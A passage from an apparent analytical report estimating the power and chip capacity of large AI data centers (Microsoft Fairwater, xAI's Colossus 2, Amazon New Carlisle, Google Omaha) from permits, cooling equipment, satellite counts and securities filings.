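| 1.44 | Uptime Institute's average for sites of 30 MW or more | 440 MW |

The value of 1.3 comes from dividing the 19.6 GW of facility power that Epoch AI estimates for all its sites by their 15.1 GW of IT power.

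Uptime's average is higher than either of Epoch AI's peak values, probably because the figures describe different kinds of buildings. A survey of large data centers includes older ones with less efficient cooling, and half-empty ones whose fixed losses are large relative to their IT load. Google, at the other extreme, designs its own facilities and has spent years improving their efficiency.

The 350 MW difference between the top and bottom rows is nearly as much as the IT power of the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin. However, only the peak PUE values are suitable for sizing a site. At a site with 1 GW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 833 MW for IT equipment, or about 399,000 GPUs at 2.09 kW each, while a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 714 MW, or about 342,000 GPUs.

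A site can use less electricity and still have a higher PUE, because fans inside a server count as IT equipment, while the pumps and chillers outside it count as overhead. A site with 100 MW of IT power, including 10 MW for server fans, and 30 MW of overhead has a PUE of 1.30. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and the overhead stays the same, the site's total power falls from 130 MW to 120 MW, but its PUE rises to 1.33.

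### What full backup includes

A data center with full backup has duplicate power feeds, which protect against faults inside the site, as well as a UPS and diesel generators. Each server has two power cords that lead back to separate transformers, batteries and switchgear. Either path can carry the whole load, so the owner buys much of this equipment twice and normally uses no more than half its capacity.

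Engineers describe a site's reliability by counting nines. A site with four nines is available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows 8.8 hours.

Microsoft chose the Atlanta site with reliable grid power in mind, and it expects to get 99.99% availability there for the cost of 99.9%. It therefore leaves out on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate feeds for the GPUs. Microsoft says it does this to save customers money and open the site sooner. The earlier opening may matter as much as the savings, given that CRE Daily reported waits of 60 to 100 weeks for a generator.

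This applies only to the GPUs. Storage and ordinary servers presumably keep more conventional backup power, because an outage there could corrupt data or interrupt services that the training run depends on.

Microsoft uses on-site energy storage at its Atlanta site to smooth the swings in power that occur when thousands of GPUs start and stop together, so battery containers in a satellite image aren't necessarily there for outages. Microsoft also reduces the swings by limiting the GPUs' power and by giving them extra work during quiet periods. The extra work raises the site's average power but not its peak.

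### What a power cut costs

A training run that saves checkpoints loses more time to a power cut than the cut itself lasts:

time lost = length of the cut + half the time between checkpoints + restart time

The middle term is half the interval because a cut is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes an hour to restart. The 1 GW site in Epoch AI's budget costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $970,000 an hour. If the site's 53 minutes of downtime come in a single cut, the run loses about 2.1 hours, worth $2.1 million, compared with 13 hours, worth $13 million, if they are spread over ten cuts. The number of cuts therefore matters more than the total downtime.

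Bernstein's estimate of $1.6 billion for a UPS works out to about $210 million a year at Epoch AI's rate for facilities. A short power cut costs about $1.3 million, so the batteries would have to prevent about 160 cuts a year to pay for themselves, which is more than any site with a reliable grid connection has. Leaving out generators and duplicate feeds saves even more.

Restarts could take longer than an hour if the sudden loss of power damages equipment, and an hour of computing may be worth more to an AI company than it costs. But even if each power cut cost five times as much, the UPS would have to prevent more than 30 a year to pay for itself. Meier and colleagues found that training runs may stop and restart tens of times a day anyway, which makes a few more interruptions easier to accept.

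The case for buying less backup is weaker for GPUs that answer users' requests, since a checkpoint can't help a customer who is waiting for a reply. Microsoft designed Fairwater for several kinds of work, not only training. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the sites, which might let the company move some of this work elsewhere during an outage, if the other sites have room.

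### Reading capacity from generator permits

When backup covers a whole site, an outsider can estimate its computing capacity from the generators in its air permit:

IT power = (number of generators − spares) × capacity per generator ÷ peak PUE

At Fairwater, this gives a figure that is much too low. Stantec's *Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024), which the engineering firm prepared for Microsoft, lists 39 main generators of 3 MW each at a data center called MKE 3B. This is almost certainly the first Fairwater site, because Microsoft's plans label the part of the campus that is now in operation "Area 3B". The calculation is:

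- 39 × 3 MW = 117 MW
- 117 MW ÷ 1.2 = 98 MW of IT power

Epoch AI's estimate of 369 MW is nearly four times as high, and subtracting spare generators would widen the gap. The 117 MW would be enough for the traditional servers, which draw roughly 37 MW, and would leave plenty for pumps and network equipment.

An outdated plan could also explain a mismatch like this. *Facility Information for 252302490 Microsoft Mount Pleasant Data Centers*, a public file from Wisconsin's environmental regulator (DNR), shows that Microsoft first applied for the permit in August 2023, before Nvidia had announced the GB200. But when Microsoft asked to change the permit in 2024, it added pollution controls and kept the same 39 generators.

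In Georgia, the permit is harder to match to Fairwater's load. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) cites records that place Fairwater within a 615-acre campus developed by QTS. *Narrative* (Lagunas, 2024), a permit review for the state's Air Protection Branch, lists 235 generators for seven buildings there. Their total capacity is between 523 and 580 MW, depending on which of two models QTS buys.

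At a peak PUE of 1.2, even 580 MW of generators suggests only 483 MW of IT power, or 69 MW per building. Epoch AI estimates that the four Fairwater buildings average 159 MW each. The review predates Microsoft's description of the Atlanta design by more than a year, and it shows only what QTS had permission to install, which may differ from what it installed.

Permits for two sites planned for OpenAI and Oracle understate the load even more:

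| Site | Generators | Generator capacity | Load | Capacity as share of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | 39 | 117 MW | about 443 MW | 26% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 45 | 87 MW | up to 3,500 MW | 2% |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 14 | about 14 MW | 1,400 MW | 1% |

The load in the first row is Epoch AI's IT power multiplied by 1.2. For Port Washington, the generator figures come from Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* and the load from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Residents Urge DNR, Deny Air Quality Permits for Data Center* (2026). The 3.5 GW load is the campus's maximum, so the share may be higher when the first buildings open.

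Planet Detroit (2026) reports that the developer of the Saline Township site told regulators it needed backup generation for only about 1% of the load. The developer's spokesperson attributed this to the site's own substation and to battery storage elsewhere. A site can have more backup than its air permit shows, because batteries don't emit exhaust.

Fuel limits are also a poor guide to capacity. In the original review of the Georgia campus, Lagunas (2023) calculated in *Narrative* that its limit of 670,000 gallons a year would let each of the 205 generators then planned run for 19.5 hours. QTS proposed that limit to keep nitrogen oxide emissions below 100 tons a year, the threshold for stricter regulation. Microsoft proposed a limit of 7.1 million gallons for 78 large generators in Wisconsin, more than ten times as much fuel for less than half the generator capacity. Nitrogen oxide emissions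 there also stay below 100 tons because catalysts remove over 90% of them. Microsoft expects the generators to run for less than 24 hours a year on average, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft to use diesel-fired generators as backup power for data centers*.

At a new AI site, the generator count is closer to a minimum than an estimate of its power draw. Cooling equipment is better evidence because GPUs can run without backup power but not without cooling. Generator permits can still reveal a project early. Microsoft applied for its first ones in Wisconsin 32 months before the building began operating, when satellite images would have shown little more than cleared land.

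## Colossus 2: on-site power plants and the test of a one-gigawatt claim

Microsoft could leave out most of Fairwater's backup power because it trusted the Georgia grid. At Colossus 2, xAI's second cluster in Memphis, the grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company set up its own gas turbines. The turbines add a cost that Epoch AI's general rate leaves out. They also limit how much computing the site could have run on any date, which helps in judging Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that the site had reached a gigawatt.

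### Turbines across the state line

xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis on March 7, 2025, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. By August 22 they could count 119 air-cooled chillers beside it, but no substation and no turbines. The turbines were in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity from there to the data center.

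Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this arrangement to opposition in Tennessee and to regulators in Mississippi, who let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI's speed also depended on renting gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two thirds of its order book. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between the two companies was to own the other 900 MW.

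Cleanview counted 27 turbines with 495 MW of capacity at Southaven in late 2025, and about 59 with 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026. By then SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, had agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

Waiting for the grid would have taken much longer. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that a connection in Northern Virginia can take seven years, and that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year. He found 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site generation. Only about 2 GW of it was operating in mid-2026, and three quarters of that belonged to the two Colossus sites.

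Colossus 2 is due to get grid power, but nobody outside the company has confirmed how much. On August 20, 2026, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, approved a request for more than 100 MW. Musk wrote on November 29 that a 500-kilovolt connection would provide "almost a gigawatt". According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had given neither that figure nor a date.

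### Permits that describe other turbines

Mississippi's environmental regulator treats the Southaven turbines as temporary because they sit on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the plant, argues that they are stationary under federal law because they can't move themselves. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running turbines without air permits or the best available pollution controls. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the suit covers 27 turbines. A federal judge has rejected attempts by the Justice Department and xAI to have the suit dismissed; *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the ruling against xAI. By late October the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

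The dispute has produced some of the best evidence about the plant. When the groups behind the lawsuit filed it, they believed the site had 33 turbines. The regulator then confirmed 46. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reports that regulators' emails later showed 59, about twice what xAI had admitted. The figure of 59 matches Cleanview's count from satellite images.

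The air permit itself is a poor guide to what was running. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent units:

- 17 × 16.5 MW = 280 MW
- 16 × 35 MW = 560 MW
- 8 × 50 MW = 400 MW

The total of 1.24 GW is close to the 1.3 GW that Cleanview saw in May, but only by coincidence. The permit covers a separate set of machines, and xAI hadn't installed any of them yet. Adding the two figures would have given about twice the site's actual generating capacity.

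The lawsuit also makes the power supply less certain. When the NAACP asked in May for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

### Plants that a utility builds

Meta took a slower route for Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.26 GW, mainly to serve the campus. Louisiana's regulators approved the plants in August 2025, and Entergy planned to open them in 2028 and 2029. They are combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. They generate far more electricity from the same gas than the trailer-mounted units at Southaven.

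Entergy owns the plants and recovers their cost through electricity bills. Meta signed a 15-year contract, but a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, so critics worry that other customers will have to pay the remaining cost. The plants feed the public grid, which can supply power when a turbine is out for repair. Colossus 2 has had to keep its own spare turbines or accept less power during repairs.

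Who owns a power plant affects where its cost appears in a budget. Entergy's plants are not part of Hyperion's capital cost, because Meta pays for them through its electricity bills. An estimator who added the price of the plants to those bills would count them twice. Rent on the turbines at Southaven is likewise a running cost until SpaceX buys them.

### What on-site generation adds

Few buyers publish what they pay for generating capacity. These are three rough comparisons:

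| Purchase | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's order from Boom Supersonic | 1.21 GW | $1.25 billion | $1,030 |
| Entergy's three plants for Hyperion | 2.26 GW | $3.2 billion | $1,410 |
| SpaceX's mobile turbines, if the deal covered all those at Southaven | 1.3 GW | $2 billion | $1,540 |

The Boom order, which Thomas describes, covers only turbines, and Boom is an aircraft company that had never sold one for power generation. Entergy's figure is a forecast for complete plants. The third row is hypothetical because the capacity SpaceX bought isn't public. If the $2 billion covered only some of the turbines at Southaven, the price per kilowatt was higher than the row shows.

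A finished plant also needs foundations, a gas supply, switchgear and pollution controls, so $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt seems a reasonable range for a developer in a hurry. Epoch AI's latest figures for Colossus 2 imply a peak PUE of 1.35. With a fifth of extra capacity for repairs, which is an assumption, 1 GW of IT power would need:

- 1 GW × 1.35 × 1.2 = 1.62 GW of generation
- 1.62 GW × $1,000 to $2,000 per kW = $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion

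That adds 4% to 9% to Epoch AI's $38 billion budget. Bernstein's figure of $2.4 billion for generators and turbines falls within that range, though it includes backup generators.

Generating power on site may hardly change the annual cost, because the owner no longer has to buy electricity. The site in Epoch AI's budget uses 7.09 million MWh a year, which costs $0.59 billion from the grid. If the turbines convert 35% of the gas's energy into electricity and gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $39 per MWh, or $0.28 billion a year. At a capital recovery factor of 0.13, the turbines add $0.21 billion to $0.42 billion a year, for a total of $0.49 billion to $0.70 billion before maintenance. Either way, the gain from opening early is much larger. At the revenue Thomas cites, a site with 1 GW of computing would earn $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion in about two to four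 months.

A draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. SpaceX removed the figure before publication. Buying a power plant could use up most of that sum, so the figure probably excludes the turbines, which xAI was largely renting. Starting with an existing warehouse also saved money. Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for the site in mid-2026, based on its usual rate, also excludes the turbines.

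### Load swings and batteries

A training cluster is hard for a small power plant to supply because its demand keeps changing. In each training step, the chips calculate at close to full power, then draw less while they wait for results to cross the network. A step may last from under a second to many seconds, and because the chips work in sync, the whole cluster's demand rises and falls with it. Demand falls further when the program pauses to save a checkpoint or a failed machine halts the run.

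When idle, the H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 22% of its peak training power. If newer servers behave similarly, a cluster whose servers are rated at 800 MW and draw 80% of that during training would drop by about 500 MW, from 640 MW to about 140 MW, within seconds of a run stopping.

Turbines can't follow changes that fast. A generator's speed sets the frequency of the current it produces, which in the United States should stay very close to 60 cycles per second. When demand suddenly drops, the generator speeds up until its controls cut the fuel, and when demand jumps, it slows down. If the frequency strays too far, protective equipment disconnects the generator or the load. The public grid spreads a sudden change in demand across many large machines, but at an isolated site a few dozen turbines have to absorb all of it.

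Batteries can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. Suppose a cluster draws 700 MW for two seconds, then 400 MW for one second, and repeats. Its average demand is 600 MW, so the turbines can run steadily at that level. The batteries supply the missing 100 MW for two seconds, then absorb the surplus 200 MW for one second. Apart from small losses, they end each cycle with the same charge they started with.

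Each cycle moves 0.06 MWh, while one Tesla Megapack, a battery the size of a shipping container, stores about 4 MWh. The number of batteries needed therefore depends on how much power they can deliver or absorb at once. xAI connected a battery facility to the Memphis building by September 2025. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reports that the facility's Megapacks smooth out peaks in consumption.

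Counting batteries from above gives at best a rough estimate of their power. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks with 324 MW at Colossus 1 in May 2025, or 1.9 MW each, but assigns only about 1 MW each to the 119 it later counted there. The difference may come from Tesla's two versions of the Megapack, one of which delivers its energy over two hours and the other a similar amount over four. Batteries only store energy, so an estimator shouldn't add their megawatts to those of the turbines.

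### From fans to megawatts

xAI published little about how fast it was filling Colossus 2, so Epoch AI relied heavily on the cooling equipment. Its model has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit. An air-cooled chiller is a rectangular box with rows of small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few very large fans.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area.
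3. Look up the capacity per unit. Epoch AI fitted separate curves for different types of equipment, using manufacturers' specifications. For air-cooled chillers, the curve relates capacity to the number of fans.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by the cooling overhead to get IT power.

For Google's Omaha building, Epoch AI checked the model's 210.5 MW against the water flow in a permit. It converted the flow with the industry's rule that each "ton" of tower capacity corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and 4,396 watts:

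- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but a match this close must be partly luck, because the permit gives a water flow, not a heat capacity. The rule assumes the water cools by 10°F in the tower. If it cooled by 12°F, the same flow would carry 254 MW of heat, and the model's estimate would be 17% too low.

The 210.5 MW figure is also cooling capacity, not IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

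Colossus 2 provides two more comparisons, using figures for IT power that Epoch AI later derived from SpaceX's filing:

| Site | Cooling model | Reference value | Model as share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, cooling capacity | 210.5 MW | 212 MW | 99% |
| Colossus 2, autumn 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW | 84% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | about 850 MW | 946 MW | 90% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, with the wrong equipment type | 1,500 MW | 369 MW | 407% |

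The first three fall within the range of 77% to 118% that Epoch AI reports for its other checks. In the second row, the estimate is for September 8 and the reference value for October 19, so xAI may have added chillers in between. Ontiveros and colleagues also put the capacity at roughly 200 MW, from a count of 119 chillers instead of 121. Both estimates work out to about 1.7 MW per chiller.

The Fairwater mix-up in the last row shows why the first step matters most. The result was too large to be plausible, but a 50% error might have gone unnoticed.

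Even with the right type of chiller, the model could in theory be off by a factor of two, as at Abilene, because a chiller can remove more heat when the outdoor air is cold or the computers can tolerate warmer water.

### The claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling, even in winter, to run the 550,000 Blackwell GPUs xAI planned for it. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch had found about 350 MW of cooling capacity and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

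At 2.09 kW of IT power each, 550,000 GPUs would need 1,150 MW, more than three times the cooling capacity that Epoch AI saw. Even if the model's estimate were too low by a factor of two, its worst-case error, the capacity would be 700 MW, still far less than the GPUs would need.

The power supply supports the same conclusion. Cleanview's record shows 495 MW of turbines at Southaven in late 2025, no further installations until March, and no utility power for Colossus 2. At a peak PUE of 1.35, 495 MW can support about 367 MW of IT power. This check is valuable because it is almost independent of the first, since Epoch AI looked at chillers in Tennessee and Cleanview looked at turbines in Mississippi.

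Epoch AI had itself been too optimistic, forecasting in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February. Komersant missed Epoch AI's January correction and credited the group's analysts with the finding that xAI had been the first company to exceed 1 GW.

### What SpaceX told investors

Companies choose their words more carefully in a securities filing than on social media, because investors can sue over false statements. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, gives the number of chips and the "compute power" of each cluster:

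| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 1.30 kW |
| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 1.91 kW |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2.00 kW |
| Colossus 2, next phase | at least 220,000 GB300s | over 400 MW | about 1.8 kW |

SpaceX doesn't define compute power, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of the site, takes it to mean server power. The first two rows support this, because SpaceX's numbers are closer to server power than to IT power. Nvidia rates an H100 server at 1.28 kW per chip, and the formula for a GB200 gives about 1.84 kW of server power, compared with 2.09 kW of IT power. As at Abilene, the "GB200 processors" must be single GPUs, because 1.91 kW is too little for two.

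The last row is less reliable because both its figures are minimums. The GB300s in the second cluster draw 2 kW each, so 220,000 of them would need 440 MW.

Judging the January claim requires dates, but the filing gives only durations. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days and the second in 64. Epoch AI records 233 days from the start of land clearing to the first cluster, so the 91 days must have started later. It is also unclear when the 64 days began. If they began when the first cluster came online, around October 19, the second was running by December 22. Epoch AI puts that date at about April 6, 2026, based on when the cooling equipment was ready.

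If the earlier date is right, Colossus 2 had 430 MW of server power in January, or 490 MW of IT power, still less than half of what Musk announced. Even that is doubtful, because running 490 MW of IT equipment at full power would have taken 539 MW even at a winter PUE of 1.10, and Southaven had 495 MW of turbines. Running only the first cluster would have taken 239 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 350 MW of cooling falls between these two totals, as expected if xAI was installing coolers before the chips they would cool.

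Colossus reaches a gigawatt only on a very generous reading that counts both sites and uses facility power rather than IT power. Colossus 1's 340 MW of IT power and Colossus 2's 490 MW add up to 830 MW, or about 1.1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.35. But Musk's post was about Colossus 2 alone. The filing uses a looser term, "gigawatt-scale", which it defines as infrastructure *designed* for approximately a gigawatt or more, so a half-finished site could qualify.

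The filing also gives the combined compute power of the two sites as about 1.0 GW. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300 MW, which leaves 700 MW for Colossus 2, more than four months after Musk's post. That corresponds to about 800 MW of IT power, or nearly 1.1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's forecast of May was therefore about right if the forecast was for facility power, which Epoch AI normally uses for such milestones.

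### The estimate for mid-2026

For June 15, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate comes from the filing's numbers:

- 210 MW + 220 MW + 400 MW = 830 MW of server power
- 830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW of IT power

An IT load of 946 MW across 440,000 GPUs is 2.15 kW per GPU. SpaceX had described the last 400 MW as a phase it expected to complete, so Epoch AI needed other evidence that the equipment was in place. The cooling it saw could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines about 900 MW. Both are slightly below 946 MW but well within the methods' uncertainty. If the newest GB300s draw 2 kW each like the earlier ones, the total would be 992 MW. A range of about 850 to 990 MW covers all of these figures.

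SpaceX reported 1.4 GW for the whole company in its next quarterly report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. If that figure is IT power and covers only the two Colossus sites, Colossus 2 had about 1,060 MW, 12% more than Epoch AI's June estimate. If it is server power, the difference is larger. SpaceX could also have added the extra capacity after June 15.

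Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, reports that Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1,680 MW of facility power as of October 28. This puts the site ahead of New Carlisle's 1,037 MW. On December 6 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days. Doubling that fast would require adding over 40 MW of IT power a day, while the fastest growth in Epoch AI's record, between April and June, averaged 6.5 MW a day. It would also require nearly 1.7 GW more facility power, of which the TVA connection Musk described would cover at most 60%.

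## Amazon, Google and Huawei sites: chips with no published price

SpaceX told investors how many Nvidia GPUs it had at Colossus 2, and Nvidia publishes the TDP and peak performance of each model. Much less information is public when the owner designs its own chips. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud business instead of selling them, and Google has done the same with nearly all its TPUs, so these chips have no list price. Some have no official TDP either.

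Epoch AI fills the gaps with its own estimates. Its chip sales data from January 2026 include these figures:

| Chip | TDP | Cost per chip | Cost per watt of TDP | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e | 225 W | $2,704 | $12 | 0.20 |
| Google TPU v5p | 540 W | $6,022 | $11 | 0.46 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | $4,059 | $11 | 0.93 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | $4,000 | $8 | 0.67 |
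| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | $15,000 | $38 | 0.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | $20,000 | $29 | 0.77 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | $25,000 | $36 | 1.00 |

A figure like $2,704 looks precise only because it comes out of a model.

The server overhead is also missing, because Amazon and Google don't publish data sheets for whole servers as Nvidia does. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 to get from chip power to IT power:

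number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip TDP × 1.74)

The 1.74 is the GB200's server overhead of 1.53 multiplied by the usual 1.14 for other IT equipment. Using it for a Trainium chip assumes that AI chips draw the same share of server power in Amazon's servers as in Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks.

### New Carlisle: from megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives this timeline for Amazon's campus for Anthropic:

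| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 23, 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 23, 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| October 19, 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |

For the first seven buildings, the formula gives:

- 500 W × 1.74 = 870 W of IT power per Trainium2
- 398 MW ÷ 870 W = 457,000 chips

In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That is 9% more than the formula gives, a good match for a calculation with so many assumed inputs. If Amazon's servers had the same overhead as an air-cooled H100 server, 1.82 instead of 1.53, the formula would give only 384,000 chips. His statement supports the total overhead of 1.74, but only if the 398 MW and the 500 W are both about right, because an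 error in either could offset an error in the overhead.

Other chip counts include sites besides New Carlisle, Indiana. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes "nearly 500,000" Trainium2 chips in several American data centers that are part of Project Rainier, Amazon's computing cluster for Anthropic. If that was the project's total, Indiana had fewer than 500,000. Less than two weeks after the interview, Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's models were running on a million Trainium2 chips in three states.

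The figure of one million chips is easier to reconcile with a large Indiana site. Epoch AI put Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, at 210,000 H100-equivalents at the time, or about 310,000 Trainium2 chips. Adding the 457,000 at New Carlisle gives about 770,000, which leaves about 230,000 for the third state and any smaller sites. Dividing New Carlisle's 398 MW among all one million chips would give each chip 398 W of IT power, less than its TDP.

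The total supply of chips also limits how many these sites can hold. In 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The old estimate relied on inferences from Project Rainier's sites and so couldn't be used to check them, but the new one uses volumes that Amazon disclosed. At 870 W per chip, the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle would hold 1.05 million chips, three quarters of the total. With the Madison County campus, the share rises to 97%, leaving hardly any for Amazon's other customers. Either Amazon kept delivering Trainium2 in 2026 or some of these buildings hold fewer Trainium2 chips than Epoch AI assumes.

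Buildings 17 and 18 probably have different chips from the older buildings. They add 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 754 in the older buildings. Buildings 19–32, which Epoch AI expects to open in 2028 with Trainium3 chips, have almost the same ratio as buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI's estimate for the site therefore seems to include some Trainium3, although its summary mentions only Trainium2. If buildings 17 and 18 have Trainium2 instead, the site has about 782,000 H100-equivalents, 4% fewer than the published figure.

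### Buildings without visible coolers

A standard Amazon building cools its servers directly with outdoor air, which leaves through chimneys in the roof. It has no rows of chillers or cooling towers outside. The fans that move the air are hidden, so an analyst can't count them or measure their diameter, and Epoch AI doesn't apply its cooling model to these buildings.

Air cooling works here because the chips are less densely packed than in a GB200 NVL72 rack. A rack with 32 Trainium2 chips would draw about 28 kW, roughly a fifth as much as the GB200 rack. A 57 MW building could still power about 65,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the air-cooled design to become less practical as racks get denser.

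Satellite images still show roofs, generators and construction work. Epoch AI counted the first seven buildings as operating once their roofs had been complete for more than five months. It dated buildings 17 and 18 with a similar rule, but added four months because the generators and cooling equipment around them looked unfinished in June 2026. The date for the site's last 127 MW is therefore estimated from a typical construction time, not from an image of a finished building.

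Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW for the full campus, based partly on an air quality permit from May 2026. Generator permits greatly understated the load at Fairwater, but Amazon's chip count makes an error that large unlikely here. If the first seven buildings had four times their estimated power, they would have enough for 1.8 million Trainium2 chips, more than Amazon is thought to have made.

Amazon's plans for the campus also fit Epoch AI's projection. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that 30 buildings will eventually draw 2.2 GW. Epoch AI projects 32 buildings with 1,925 MW of IT power, which comes to 2.3 GW at the peak PUE of 1.2 it usually assumes for hyperscalers.

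### Omaha: working out which TPUs are inside

Google hasn't said which chips are in its Omaha data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each of the three buildings 79 MW of IT power but very different amounts of computing:

| Building | Operating since | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |

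The differences come from the opening dates, because Epoch AI infers each building's chips from what Google was receiving about a quarter earlier. Building 1 opened in the second quarter of 2024, so the relevant deliveries are those of the first quarter:

| Chip | Number | Combined TDP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 416,000 | 94 MW | 83,000 |
| TPU v5p | 83,000 | 45 MW | 39,000 |
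| Total | 500,000 | 139 MW | 121,000 |

If the building got the two chips in the same proportions:

- 79 MW ÷ 1.74 = 45 MW of chip power
- 45 MW ÷ 139 MW = 33% of the quarter's deliveries
- 33% × 121,000 = 40,000 H100-equivalents

This reproduces Epoch AI's figure and implies about 137,000 v5e and 27,000 v5p chips. The same calculation for building 2, with deliveries from the third quarter of 2024, gives about 46,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 48,000 in the record. For building 3, v6e chips alone would give 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also lists the newer TPU v7 at the site, so the v7 presumably does about as much computing per watt as the v6e.

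The method can't show what Google installed. It seems unlikely that a single building took a third of the TPUs Google received in a quarter, since the company was also filling other sites. Google may have filled the building over a longer period, partly with older chips. The TPU v4 does less than half as much 8-bit computing per watt as the mix above, so a large share of v4s would lower the estimate considerably.

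Some of the chips may not be TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing, and Google has also ordered many Nvidia GPUs. Building 3 has enough power for about 38,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would provide 96,000 H100-equivalents, 14% fewer than with TPUs. The type of chip affects the cost far more, because Google would have paid over a billion dollars for those GPUs and about $0.5 billion for the TPUs.

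Epoch AI has already revised its estimate because its assumptions changed. In June 2026 it put the first two buildings, which had been running since 2024, at 65,000 H100-equivalents, and by September it had raised the figure to 88,000.

The power figure could be a bigger source of error. The seven cooling towers at one Omaha building can remove about 210 MW of heat, enough for at least 175 MW of IT equipment, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW per building. Some of the towers may be spares. Epoch AI also aims to count only AI computing, and Google could be using the rest of the building for services such as Search and YouTube. But if TPUs filled all 175 MW, the building would have 2.2 times as much AI computing as Epoch AI lists.

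### What a TPU costs Google

Google pays Broadcom, a chip company that helps turn its designs into finished TPUs and arranges the manufacturing. Broadcom reports revenue but not the price per chip. One way to infer the price is to start with an estimate of the manufacturing cost and add Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

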